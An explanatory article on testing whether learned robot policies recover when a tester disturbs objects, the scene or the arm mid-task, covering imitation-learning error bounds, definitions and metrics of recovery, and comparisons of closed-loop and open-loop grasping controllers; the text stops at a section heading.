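# Disturbing robots mid-task to test whether their policies recover

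## How robot policies act and why testers interfere with them

In a mid-task perturbation test, a tester changes the objects, the scene or the robot after a task has begun, then watches whether the robot still completes it. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known example in which a real robot arm pushes a T-shaped block across a table towards a marked target. While the arm is making its last small adjustments, a person reaches in and shifts the block. The arm switches to pushing from the opposite side and brings the block back into place. The program had learned the task from recordings of people doing it, and the correction came from that learning, not from a rule someone had written for moved blocks. Testers run these tests to find out how far they can rely on such corrections.

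### What a policy takes in and puts out

A policy is a learned program that turns a robot's observations into motor commands. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) writes a policy as π(A | o). The observation o contains one or more camera images, readings of the robot's joints and gripper, and, for policies that accept language, a written instruction. The output A is usually a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. Most of the models in the survey use only the current observation and keep no record of what happened earlier in the task.

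Google's RT-2, a robot model from 2023, illustrates this cycle. As Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the model receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do next. It outputs numbers that encode a position and angle for the gripper and how far it should open. The arm moves a few inches, and then the model receives the same question with a new image. A simple task can take dozens of these rounds. The largest version of RT-2 completed one to three rounds a second.

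The fresh image makes this closed-loop control, in which the controller keeps taking new observations and corrects its actions. An open-loop controller carries out a fixed plan without taking new observations, so if someone shifts the T-shaped block, the arm sweeps through the place where the block used to be. Many modern policies mix the two. They choose each chunk of actions from a new observation. But they carry out the actions within a chunk open loop, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

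With closed-loop control, the policy's input reflects the block's new position after it is shifted. Whether the policy then produces a useful push depends on what it has learned, and therefore on how it was trained.

### How researchers train policies

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. A person steers the robot through the task many times, usually by remote control, while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. Chi and colleagues used 136 demonstrations for the real T-block task. A neural network then learns to produce the command that goes with each image. This is supervised learning, as used to train networks to label photographs, but with actions instead of labels. The network is trained to match the demonstrator's commands closely, and the training objective doesn't measure whether the robot succeeds at the task.

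People do the same job in different ways. If one demonstrator moves the arm round the left side of a block and another moves it round the right, a network that averages the two routes will drive the arm into the block. A diffusion policy is a behaviour-cloned policy that avoids this averaging. During training, software adds random noise to a demonstrated action sequence, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the camera images. At run time, the policy starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps until a usable action sequence remains. Different random starts can lead to different routes, but each run produces only one. In Chi and colleagues' real-robot experiments, ten removal steps took about a tenth of a second. The robot carries out part of the sequence, and then the policy repeats the process with new images.

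A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a network trained first on text and pictures, mostly from the web, and then on robot recordings so that it can output actions. RT-2 was the first. Lee recounts a trial in which researchers set a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of three celebrities and typed "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The robot moved the can to the right photograph, although Swift appeared nowhere in its robot data. Recent VLAs include *π0.7* (2026), from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, and the Google DeepMind model that Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. VLAs still learn their movements mainly from human demonstrations, so in a disturbance test many of them can be treated as behaviour-cloned policies that have also learned from much broader data. A newer, related kind of model, the world-action model, predicts how the scene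 will change as well as what the robot should do, and is usually built from a network that generates video.

Reinforcement learning adds practice. The robot attempts the task, a reward signal records how the attempt went, and training makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely. Identifying those actions is the hard part. In an example from Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a robot struggles to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder at a bad angle earlier. The company addresses this with a value function, a model that estimates how far the robot is from completing the task at any point. An action counts as good if the estimate improves after it, even if the task is far from finished. The method also uses corrections from people who take over the controls when the robot errs. The source of the data matters most for the comparisons to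 come, because a robot that practises collects examples of its own misses and drops, which are rare in a demonstrator's recordings.

### Why a clean run says little about recovery

A policy can do very well on clean runs, which have no perturbations, and still have almost no ability to recover, that is, to complete the original task after something has gone wrong. Skilled people make the demonstrations, so the recordings mostly show the task going right. When the policy makes a small error, such as putting the gripper slightly to one side of a cup or knocking something over, the scene differs a little from anything in the recordings, which makes a second, larger error more likely. Physical Intelligence says this process explains why demonstration-trained robots commonly reach a 50% success rate without much difficulty but are very hard to bring close to 100%.

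Chi and colleagues tested a policy that had to unroll a dog mat with two robot arms. It succeeded in 75% of 20 trials. Most of the failures began with a missed first grasp, after which the policy struggled to correct itself and repeated the same movement. A bad state like this, which a policy reaches through its own actions, is a natural failure. The success rate alone doesn't show that a single missed grasp could end the attempt.

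Benchmark scores can be even more misleading. Kadam and Parsa review results on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks on which several models now score 97% or more. OpenVLA and π0, two well-known VLAs, both scored above 90% on the standard version. On LIBERO-PRO, a stricter version, both fell to 0% when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. A later model, π0.5, scored 38% in one group of tasks. These are initial-condition shifts, changes made before the run starts, so they do not test whether a policy can correct itself mid-task. But they show that a policy can score highly while handling only a narrow range of situations, and a mid-task error can take it outside that range just as a new starting position can.

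### The compounding-error argument

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put the snowballing of errors into mathematical form. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs something between 0, when all is well, and 1, the worst possible. Let ε be the average probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as a bound on the expected total cost J:

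J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

As long as the policy has copied the expert exactly, it remains in the situations where ε describes its error rate, so the chance that it makes a first mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε. After that mistake, ε no longer bounds its error rate, and each of the remaining steps, at most T, could add the full loss of 1. Multiplying the probability Tε by the maximum loss T gives T²ε.

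If a learned policy mismatches the expert on one action in a thousand, its total penalty on a 100-step task could exceed the expert's by up to 10. That limit rises to 40 at 200 steps and to 1,000 at 1,000 steps, the worst possible result for a run of that length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore gives the bound for a deterministic expert as the smaller of T and T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the mismatch rate. It attributes the squared term to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake.

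The bound assumes this inability because it has to cover policies that never recover from anything, and Ross and colleagues cite constructed problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of T. They also prove a second bound, in which the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo the damage within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But ε must then be the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and ordinary demonstrations contain no data on those. Their procedure, DAgger, collects this data by letting the policy run and asking the expert for the right action in every state it visited, then trains the policy again on the enlarged dataset.

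*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the quadratic growth in the classical result is avoidable even without further access to the expert. The performance gap between learner and expert grows at most linearly with task length if the expert is deterministic, the same network chooses the action at every step, that network can represent the expert, and training uses the logarithmic loss, a standard objective. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled for length, the gap did not widen as the runs grew longer.

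Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for robots. Motor commands are continuous, so a cloned policy will almost never match the expert's exactly, and an error rate that counts mismatches is useless. They instead measure the size of the errors, and construct systems on which a smooth, deterministic cloned policy does worse than its training error suggests by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. These systems are stable, meaning that the effect of an outside disturbance dies away by itself. The proof does not cover diffusion policies or action chunks, both of which reduced the performance loss in their simulations.

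Part of the reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that an imperfect policy can amplify an earlier error each time it acts on a new observation, while on a stable system a stretch of open-loop actions gives the error time to fade. For systems that are not stable, they recommend adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations show what the expert does when slightly off the usual path.

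These theorems concern the worst case over whole classes of problems. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also has continuous commands, but its errors did not grow with the length of the run. So the theory gives good reason to distrust clean runs, but it can't be used to predict what a particular policy will do when a cup tips over, and testers have to tip the cup to find out.

Testers deliberately create disturbed states, called injected failures, because a good policy rarely fails naturally and no two natural failures are alike. Injecting a failure lets testers choose when it happens and present much the same problem to several policies. However, a hand reaching into the scene can produce situations that the policy would seldom or never get into on its own, so a poor result under disturbance doesn't necessarily mean that the policy fails often in ordinary use.

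### The usual interventions

Six kinds of interference account for most of the tests:

- Moving the target. The tester slides, turns or carries off the object that the robot is working on, or the place where it is meant to go. Chi and colleagues, for instance, moved a pizza base by hand while a robot was spreading sauce on it.
- Blocking or breaking a grasp. The tester gets in the way of the fingers, pulls the object out of them or forces the gripper open. The policy then has to respond to an empty hand, which can be hard to make out in a camera image when the fingers cover the object.
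- Pushing the arm. The objects stay where they are, but the robot has to continue from a pose that perhaps no demonstrator ever passed through.
- Hiding the camera view, often with nothing more than a hand in front of the lens. Nothing in the task has changed, so the right response is to carry on sensibly until the picture returns.
- Undoing a finished step, such as taking a cup back off its saucer. A policy that keeps no record of the past has to work out from the current image alone that an earlier step is due again. A policy that does keep one may be misled by it.
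- Changing the instruction. This applies only to policies that accept language. Kadam and Parsa describe one system, Hi Robot, that takes spoken or typed corrections from a user during the task and turns them into new subtasks for the controller. They also report that many models in a second stricter version of LIBERO largely ignored their instructions. On a clean run with only one obvious thing to do, a policy of that kind can still score well.

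## What counts as recovery

To measure recovery, a tester has to know that the disturbance began after the robot started the task, that the robot would have failed if it had simply continued what it was doing, and that success was still possible. Many well-known "perturbation" benchmarks, like LIBERO-PRO, don't meet the first condition because they make their changes before the robot starts.

### Changes before the run and changes during it

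*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) varies seven things in the LIBERO tasks: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. The success rate of the VLA π0 fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. A newer world-action model, described in *ΔWAM* (2026), reaches 96.2% in the same category and 87.8% overall. The starting-pose scores are not recovery rates, because an arm that is only starting the task has no half-finished movement to abandon and no earlier progress to lose.

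In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) changed 14 properties of the scene, such as an object's colour or friction, or the camera's position. They describe this as covariate shift, meaning that the policy's inputs differ from those in training but the right action for a given input stays the same.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) is a less clear case. It sets the lighting once, when the scene resets, but blurs every camera frame and shifts it by a small random number of pixels. This interference lasts for the whole run, yet there is no moment when a working plan stops working. π0.5 even did slightly better with the visual changes, scoring 69% compared with 65% without them. These scores measure robustness, the ability to keep working under altered conditions.

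Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, measured how much the timing of a change matters. A simulated robot carries out chains of five instructions, and the change affects one of them. Each case runs three times, with identical actions up to the start of that instruction. Averaged over ten policies, success was 69.9% with no change, 60.5% when the change was present from the start of the instruction, and 63.0% when it occurred while the robot was moving. The change therefore lowered success by 9.4 points when it was present from the start and by 6.9 points when it occurred mid-motion.

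That gain came from changes to what the robot saw, such as sensor noise, which did less harm when the arm was already partway through its motion. When the object, its destination or the robot itself was moved, timing had no detectable effect. So a mid-task change is not necessarily harder than the same change made beforehand, and a score for one can't replace a score for the other.

### Recoverable states

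Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, give a formal definition. Let s be the state of robot and scene after something has gone wrong. It is a recoverable failure if:

- the task's goal is unmet in s;
- continuing the current plan from s would not reach the goal;
- some other sequence of actions from s would.

They also require that the robot's own action caused the failure. This condition must be dropped for the definition to cover failures caused by a tester.

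If a bowl slides a centimetre during the approach but the planned grasp still closes on its rim, the change is a harmless variation because the policy can keep its current plan. If the bowl rolls off the table and out of reach, no sequence of actions will work, so failure from there is not evidence that the policy is bad at recovering.

For a closed-loop policy, "current plan" has to mean the course of action already under way, continued without correction. If it meant whatever the policy was about to do, a policy about to correct itself would not count as being in a failure state, and so no policy could recover from a failure of its own.

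Testers usually show that recovery is possible by producing a sequence of actions that achieves it. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a state recoverable if the original instruction and success criterion still apply and other policies could complete the task. They tried each candidate state 20 times, five times with each of four policies, and kept those with between 2 and 18 successes. They also discarded states in which the task was irreversibly damaged and those from which the original policy later recovered on its own. Discarding the latter removes small slips that policies correct as they go, so the remaining states are harder to recover from than a typical error.

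Other testers use human judgement or the design of the disturbance to establish that the task is still feasible. In Pakdamansavoji's study, a person inspected 400 disturbed cases and judged 398 still feasible and two unclear. In its real-robot tests, *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) displaced either the gripper or the target object but kept the object within reach, and also kept it in view when the object was moved. Visibility matters because a policy can have no way to complete a physically possible task if its camera can't see the object.

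Whether a robot can recover also depends on how much time it has left. Pakdamansavoji sent arms back to the start of an instruction, but the steps they had already used still counted toward the limit. One policy's success rate was then 12.4 points lower than in runs with the full 360 steps. When both sets of runs had the same number of steps, the gap fell to 1.3 points.

### Four levels of recovery

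Liu and colleagues sort recoverable failures into four levels. Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a plate:

1. **Retry the action.** The gripper closes beside the bowl and comes up empty, but the bowl hasn't moved. The same grasp can work on a second try.
2. **Adapt the action.** The fingers have knocked the bowl a few centimetres aside. It is still upright and within reach, but the robot needs a new approach.
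3. **Restore the object's state.** The bowl has landed upside down. The robot has to turn it over before it can go on with the task.
4. **Clear an obstruction elsewhere.** The bowl is fine, but a bottle has fallen across the plate. The instruction doesn't mention the bottle, yet the robot has to move it.

The level depends on the minimum the robot must do to recover, regardless of how dramatic the accident looks. Liu and colleagues assign level 2 to a moka pot lying on its side if the robot can still grasp it from a different angle. At levels 3 and 4, the robot must do something that the instruction never mentions and ordinary demonstrations rarely include, and success rates in their tests are much lower.

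### Does a reactive policy recover?

Many learned policies have no separate component for detecting errors. The policy that pushed the T-shaped block back into place turned images into actions both before and after the hand came in. One view is that this was clearly a recovery, because the disturbance ruined the push under way and the robot still finished the job. On this view, a robot can recover without identifying what went wrong, just as people who stumble often regain their balance before they know what tripped them.

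The opposing view is that the policy only acted correctly in a new state. A policy without memory responds to a block that someone has moved just as it would if the run had started with the block there. On this view, recovery requires detecting that an action did not have its intended result. That might matter in cases like one Liu and colleagues recorded, where a robot misses a bowl, then moves its empty gripper along the usual route to the plate as if it held the bowl.

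But a purely reactive policy could also turn back for the bowl, if it had been trained on enough scenes with an empty gripper and a bowl still on the table. A single success or failure therefore can't show how the policy works, though several kinds of test could.

A tester can put the policy into the same disturbed state twice, once with its memory and queued actions intact and once freshly started. If it does equally well both times, its performance doesn't depend on that memory or those actions. Pakdamansavoji ran a similar test, which reset the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but kept the altered camera view. All ten policies did worse, but the arm had also lost its progress, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The lack of a timing effect for moved objects fits the "new state" view, but the harm from an outdated plan and the benefit of earlier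 progress could also have cancelled out.

Another test uses states that look alike but require different actions, for instance when the fingers hide whether the bowl is between them. A policy that receives only the current image must treat both cases the same. When Liu and colleagues gave two VLAs earlier camera frames as well, OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate rose from 24.6% to 30.0% on one group of tasks, while GR00T N1.5's hardly changed.

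Testers can also add explicit recovery to an unchanged controller. In *Imagining Recovery* (2026), a frozen policy completed 21 of 100 disturbed episodes on a real robot, and 90 of 100 with an added recovery mechanism. *DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from written robot programs that already included checks and retries. These programs completed 58.7% of 801 disturbed simulated cases, and 77.7% with added diagnosis and recovery routines under the same step limit. Both comparisons show that the original controller failed in many cases where recovery was possible. They don't show that detection caused the improvement, because the additions also gave the robot new ways to respond.

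Yi and colleagues therefore also counted responses separately. Among 161 runs with an identifiable fault, the system responded in 126 and then completed the task in 94 of those. A response could be an alarm or just an adjusted grasp, so a controller that never raises an alarm can still count as responding. Testers can see whether the task was completed but often can't see whether the policy registered an error, so it is better to count recoveries by outcome and record detection separately.

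### Measuring recovery

Suppose two policies each attempt the same 100 cases, once clean and once disturbed:

| | Clean success | Disturbed success | Points lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95% | 57% | 38 | 57/95 = 0.60 |
| Policy B | 70% | 56% | 14 | 56/70 = 0.80 |

Policy A succeeds slightly more often than policy B when disturbed, but B keeps much more of its undisturbed performance. Published rankings use both kinds of measure. Fei and colleagues report both raw success and points lost, while Pumacay and colleagues rank policies by percentage change.

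For someone choosing a robot, raw success matters more. A leads in both columns, so it will complete more tasks no matter how often this kind of disturbance occurs. But raw success is a poor guide to recovery, because A's general skill at the task offsets its large loss when disturbed. The share retained shows that loss. It also gives a rough idea of results under heavier interference. If a second disturbance in the same run cut success by the same factor again, A would fall to 34% and B only to 45%. That is a strong assumption, since the second disturbance may hit a scene that is already in a mess.

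The share of its clean success rate that a policy retains is misleading when that rate is low. A policy that succeeds in 2% of both clean and disturbed runs retains 100% of its success rate but is useless. The number of percentage points lost can also mislead. When Fei and colleagues changed the object layout, the VLA model UniVLA lost 61 points and OpenVLA lost 45, but UniVLA still succeeded slightly more often (34.3% against 31.6%).

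Both measures compare totals and don't follow individual cases. B failed 30 of its clean runs and may have completed some of those cases when disturbed. Its 56 disturbed successes might include as few as 26 of the 70 cases it solved cleanly, which would make the true share of preserved successes 0.37 instead of 0.80. For A, the possible range is only 0.55 to 0.60. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) pairs each disturbed run with an undisturbed one that has the same starting state, random seed and actions up to the change, so testers can see which successes were lost.

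Disturbed success differs from the recovery success rate, which counts only runs that needed a recovery. Suppose the disturbance was harmless in 30 of A's 100 runs, and A completed 29 of those and 28 of the other 70. Its disturbed success is 57%, but its recovery success rate is 40%. Yi and colleagues record separately whether a disturbance was applied, whether it had a physical effect and whether the task succeeded. The choice of denominator can change a result severalfold. In Pakdamansavoji's tests, a block slipping from the gripper lowered success by 4.9 points in the cases where it happened, but by 1.6 points averaged over all planned cases, because in many of them the robot wasn't holding a block at the chosen moment.

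The overall recovery rate also depends on the mix of failures in the test. A policy that recovers from 50% of missed grasps and 5% of obstructions scores 41% if missed grasps make up 80% of the failures, and 27.5% if the two are equally common. Testers should therefore report a separate recovery rate for each type of failure.

Recovery time distinguishes quick corrections from slow ones, but measuring it requires a clear end point. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) measures the time from the disturbance until the policy's predicted action is close to the undisturbed path again. Under this definition, a robot that finds a good new route may never count as recovered, and a robot that returns to the old path may count as recovered even if it then drops the object.

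Averaging only over successful runs can also make the better system look slower. In Yi and colleagues' tests, the original programs averaged 213 control steps per successful run, against 227 with the added recovery routines. Over all runs, including failures, the original programs averaged 329 steps, against 310 with the routines. A likely reason is that the routines rescued difficult cases, which take longer. The original programs failed in these cases, so their average over successful runs excluded them.

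Counting attempts helps to expose blind repetition. If a grasp works 30% of the time and a miss leaves the object where it was, a policy that just repeats the grasp will succeed within three attempts 66% of the time and within ten attempts 97% of the time. A generous time limit can therefore make such a policy look good at recovering. In practice, misses often do harm. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a bowl stood between the gripper and a wine bottle. The policy reached for the bottle anyway, hitting the bowl again and leaving the scene harder to put right.

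## Moving the object during a grasp

Grasping is convenient for mid-task perturbation tests because the tester only has to slide the object as the hand approaches and then check whether the robot ends up holding it. Researchers have used such tests mainly to compare controllers that observe the object once with those that keep observing it.

### Grasping from a single image

Many learned grasping systems of the 2010s chose each grasp from a single depth image, which records the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. Software proposed many possible grasps, a neural network scored them, and the arm moved to the best one and closed its fingers without taking another image. Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2018), in *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping*, give computing time as the main reason for this. Choosing a grasp took from about a second to tens of seconds, too long to repeat while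 the arm was moving.

The chosen grasp consists of a position in the robot's workspace, an angle and a finger opening. If someone slides a mug 10 cm to the left after the camera takes its image, the stored position does not change, so the fingers close where the mug was.

The robot can also cause the shift by bumping the object as it reaches for it. *GOTT* (2026) lists this among the failures of two open-loop systems, which averaged a 35% success rate across four real-world tasks, while a closed-loop controller averaged 80%. The systems also chose their grasps differently, so the closed loop may not account for the whole gap.

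### Recomputing the grasp on the way

A closed-loop grasping controller repeatedly chooses its target as the hand approaches. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) trained a network for this on more than 800,000 grasp attempts made by between 6 and 14 robot arms over two months. The network takes the current camera image and a possible hand movement, and estimates the probability that the robot will pick something up if it makes that movement and then closes its fingers.

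The controller samples 64 movements, keeps the six with the highest estimated chance of success and samples 64 more around them. After three rounds it starts the best movement, then repeats the search with a new image, two to five times a second. If closing the fingers immediately is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best movement, the gripper closes. If closing is no more than half as likely to succeed, the hand rises before it moves, to avoid hitting other objects. When an object slides away, the estimate for closing the fingers at the old spot should fall, and the hand should lift and follow the object.

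Levine and colleagues' controller failed in 20% of 100 attempts to grasp unfamiliar objects from a bin. An open-loop version with the same network design and training data failed 43% of the time. Nobody deliberately moved the objects in these trials, so the results show the value of constant correction in ordinary grasping but don't measure recovery after an object is moved. The evidence that the robot can follow a moved object is a written description and a video.

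### Shifting a sheet of paper

Viereck, ten Pas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a visuomotor controller for real world robotic grasping*, did count such recoveries. Their robot had a depth sensor on its wrist. A network trained entirely in simulation estimated how far the hand would be from the nearest workable grasp after a given sideways movement or turn. At each step the controller chose the movement that the network predicted would bring the hand closest to a workable grasp, made half of it and lowered the hand by a centimetre. Making only part of the movement limits the harm from a single bad estimate.

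The experimenters tipped a pile of ten objects onto a sheet of paper, then disturbed the grasp by moving the paper a random amount after the controller's third step. They compared their controller with grasp pose detection, a strong method that chooses a grasp from one image and carries it out open loop.

| | Closed loop | Open loop |
|---|---|---|
| Single objects, not moved | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Pile of objects, not moved | 88.9% | 94.8% |
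| Pile of objects, shifted once | 77.3% of 75 grasps | 22.5% of 49 grasps |

The open-loop method dropped 72 percentage points after the shift, while the closed-loop controller dropped 12. Poor grasp choice doesn't explain the open-loop method's large drop, since it was slightly better on the undisturbed pile. The two methods used different depth sensors, but this is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because both did well when nothing moved. The open-loop method probably made fewer attempts because three failures in a row ended a run.

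It still succeeded 11 times after the paper had moved. Viereck and colleagues don't give the size of the shifts, and some may have been too small to spoil the planned grasp. Another object in the pile can also slide into the place where the gripper is about to close, and the test counted grasping any object as a success.

### Setting a minimum displacement

Morrison and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty with a simple rule. After the grasp attempt began, a person moved the object once by hand, shifting it at least 100 mm and turning it at least 25 degrees. A grid on the table let the researchers check both amounts.

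GG-CNN (Generative Grasping Convolutional Neural Network) turns a depth image into three maps of the same size, instead of scoring candidate grasps one by one. For each pixel, the maps give the estimated quality of a grasp centred there, the angle of the gripper and the width of its opening. The best grasp is at the pixel with the highest estimated quality. The full calculation takes 19 milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with a camera that delivers 30 images a second.

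An object often has several grasps of nearly equal quality, so a fast controller could make the hand waver between them. To prevent this, the controller takes the three best peaks on the quality map and follows the one closest to its previous target. It moves the hand at a speed proportional to the remaining distance.

The researchers tried each of the twenty objects ten times. Eight were "adversarial" 3D-printed shapes, with curved and sloping surfaces that are hard to grip, and twelve were household items such as a mug and a screwdriver.

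| | Closed loop, object moved | Closed loop, object still | Open loop, object still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial objects | 66/80 (83%) | 65/80 (81%) | 67/80 (84%) |
| Household objects | 106/120 (88%) | 109/120 (91%) | 110/120 (92%) |

In total, the closed-loop controller succeeded in 172 of 200 attempts with moved objects and 174 of 200 with still ones. Moving the object made almost no measurable difference, although with this many trials the true effect could be about seven percentage points in either direction.

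The minimum distance makes a success much more informative. The researchers limited the gripper's opening to about 70 mm, so an object moved 100 mm will normally be out of reach if the hand continues to the old target. A robot that grasps the object anyway must have corrected its course. If testers only nudge the object, a controller that ignores the change can score well. Stating a minimum instead of "a random amount" also lets another laboratory set up a similar test.

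Morrison and colleagues didn't run the open-loop version on moved objects because they judged that no attempt could succeed. That is a reasonable inference from the geometry, but they didn't test it. A long object pushed along its own length, for example, might still lie partly between the fingers.

The rule also doesn't specify when to shift the object, which matters for this robot because its depth camera gives no accurate readings closer than 150 mm. The controller therefore stops updating its target when the gripper is about 70 mm from the object. It moves the rest of the way open loop, so a shift during that stretch should make the grasp fail, just as it does with the older method.

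The same constant correction also compensates for errors in the robot's own movements. When Morrison and colleagues added simulated errors to the arm's motion and kept the objects still, open-loop success fell as low as 38%. The closed-loop controller succeeded, in the worst case, in 68% of attempts on adversarial objects and 73% on household ones.

### Taking the object out of the fingers

In the tests described so far, the object moved while the hand was still approaching. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) ran a harsher test in *QT-Opt*, pushing a tennis ball out of the way the first time it was between the gripper's fingers. Their policy then grasped the ball in 28 of 38 attempts (74%). An earlier method, based on the work of Levine and colleagues, succeeded in 4 of 25 (16%).

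Both controllers took new images throughout, so closed-loop control alone can't explain the difference. The earlier method picks whichever movement looks best for the next grasp, and a fixed rule closes the gripper. QT-Opt is a reinforcement-learning method, trained on 580,000 real grasp attempts with a reward for holding an object above a certain height at the end. Its policy controls the fingers directly, so it can reopen them and try again within the 20-step limit. This ability probably explains much of its advantage, though the experiment didn't test it separately. The experiment also has no score for the tennis ball without the push, so how much the push reduced success is unknown.

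QT-Opt is better known for its 96% success rate on unfamiliar objects, but that figure comes from undisturbed trials. Much of the other evidence for recovery is in pictures and video, which show the robot following a ball that rolls out of the gripper and taking a firmer hold on an object that has begun to slip. In another example, a tester pushes an object out of the gripper and the robot picks up a different one. That counts as a successful grasp, but it would fail a task that required the first object.

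Kalashnikov and colleagues' policy also decides when to end an attempt. It stops choosing actions at that point, so it cannot recover if the object slips later. In one test without disturbances, many of the failures involved a soft toy octopus. The robot lifted the toy by a tentacle and ended the attempt, and the toy then slipped out as the arm continued to rise.

Researchers can count regrasps as well as film them. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026) gives a robot hand 20 seconds per episode and records which attempt first succeeds. Retries accounted for a larger share of successes on unfamiliar objects than on training objects. These shares exclude episodes that never succeeded, so they only make sense alongside the overall success rate. The retries also followed natural failures, since no tester interfered.

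### Later tests, and objects that keep moving

Researchers still use the single shift. *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025), for example, moved or turned each of four objects once, just after the robot started.

In *Grasp-MPC*, Yamada, Murali and colleagues (2025) moved the object later in the grasp. Their robot first travels to a point about 10 cm from the predicted grasp. It then compares many possible short movements, using a network that estimates how close each would bring it to a successful grasp, while avoiding obstacles. When they moved the object after the robot had reached that point, the robot succeeded in 18 of 30 trials (60%). With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Yamada and colleagues call the displacements large but give no measurements, and they ran no open-loop trials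 for comparison. They had trained the network only on movements that began about 15 cm from a grasp, so a large displacement could take the robot well beyond its training data.

*T(R,O) Grasp* (Fei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did compare its controller with open-loop grasping, in simulation. A four-fingered hand had to grasp ten unfamiliar objects that either drifted at 5 cm a second or were randomly nudged by up to 1.25 cm and 30 degrees every quarter of a second. The controller computed a new grasp every quarter of a second, 30 times in all, using the previous grasp as a guide. It succeeded in 89.3% of the trials with drifting objects and 91.0% of those with random nudges, while open-loop grasping succeeded in none. A drifting object travels 37.5 cm during the test, so a grasp planned at the start will be far off target by the end. The researchers also had a real robot grasp objects from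 a moving conveyor belt, but show this only in pictures and video.

After a single shift, the object lies still again and a controller that finds its new position can finish the grasp as usual, but an object on a belt keeps moving while the fingers close. *Multi-fingered Dynamic Grasping for Unknown Objects* (Burkhardt, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used a real five-fingered hand whose camera, like Morrison and colleagues', often lost the object just before contact. The controller estimates the object's speed to predict where the object will be when the camera can no longer follow it. The hand succeeded in 71.7% of 120 grasps at belt speeds from 0 to 220 mm a second. The success rate was 90% with the belt still, 50% at 60 mm a second and 90% again at 180, though with only ten grasps at each speed, part of that variation may be chance.

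### Why the success rates can't be ranked

| Study | Disturbance | Robot | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viereck and colleagues | Pile shifted once, distance not given | Real, two fingers | 77% |
| Morrison and colleagues | Object moved once, at least 100 mm and 25° | Real, two fingers | 83% and 88% |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | Ball pushed out from between the fingers | Real, two fingers | 74% |
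| Burkhardt and colleagues | Object on a belt at up to 220 mm/s | Real, five fingers | 72% |
| Yamada and colleagues | Object moved once near the end, distance not given | Real, two fingers | 60% |
| Fei, Xu and colleagues | Object drifting or nudged throughout | Simulated, four fingers | 89% and 91% |

The tests used different disturbances and objects, so these figures don't show that grasping controllers became worse at recovery between 2018 and 2025. The disturbances differ in size and timing, and recovery is harder when someone pushes a ball out of closing fingers than when a mug moves while the hand is still 30 cm away. GG-CNN's gripper also came straight down onto a single object on a table, while Grasp-MPC can approach from any direction.

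The studies also define success differently. Yamada and colleagues required the robot to carry the object back to its starting position without dropping it. In the simulation by Fei, Xu and colleagues, a grasp passes the standard test if the object moves less than 2 cm in the hand when pushed from six directions. The number of tries also varies, since QT-Opt's policy could close its fingers repeatedly within an attempt, while GG-CNN's controller closed them once.

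Morrison and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by repeating the sheet-of-paper experiment with similar objects and their own rule for moving them. They succeeded in 76 of 94 grasps (81%), slightly more than Viereck and colleagues' 77%. But how far the objects moved in the original experiment is unknown, so even this comparison can't show which controller recovers better. Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable. In the two studies that ran both kinds of controller on moved objects, the closed-loop one succeeded in more than three-quarters of its attempts, while the open-loop one succeeded in fewer than a quarter on the shifted pile and in none in the simulation.

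### What a grasp test leaves out

A grasp is one short skill that ends when the object is in the hand. The right action depends almost entirely on where the object is now, so a controller without memory is at little disadvantage. Kalashnikov and colleagues designed their method assuming that the current observation contains everything the policy needs. That assumption can fail in a longer task, because the robot may also need a record of which steps it has finished.

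Most of these tests also involve a single object or accept any object from a pile. Viereck and colleagues' controller heads for the nearest workable grasp, regardless of the object. That suits clearing a table, but a robot using it to put a particular cup on a saucer could pick up the wrong cup. When an object moves, the robot usually only has to approach it again, which is the second of Liu and colleagues' four levels of recovery. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a robot would turn an overturned bowl upright or clear a fallen bottle from a plate.

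## How soon a policy can react
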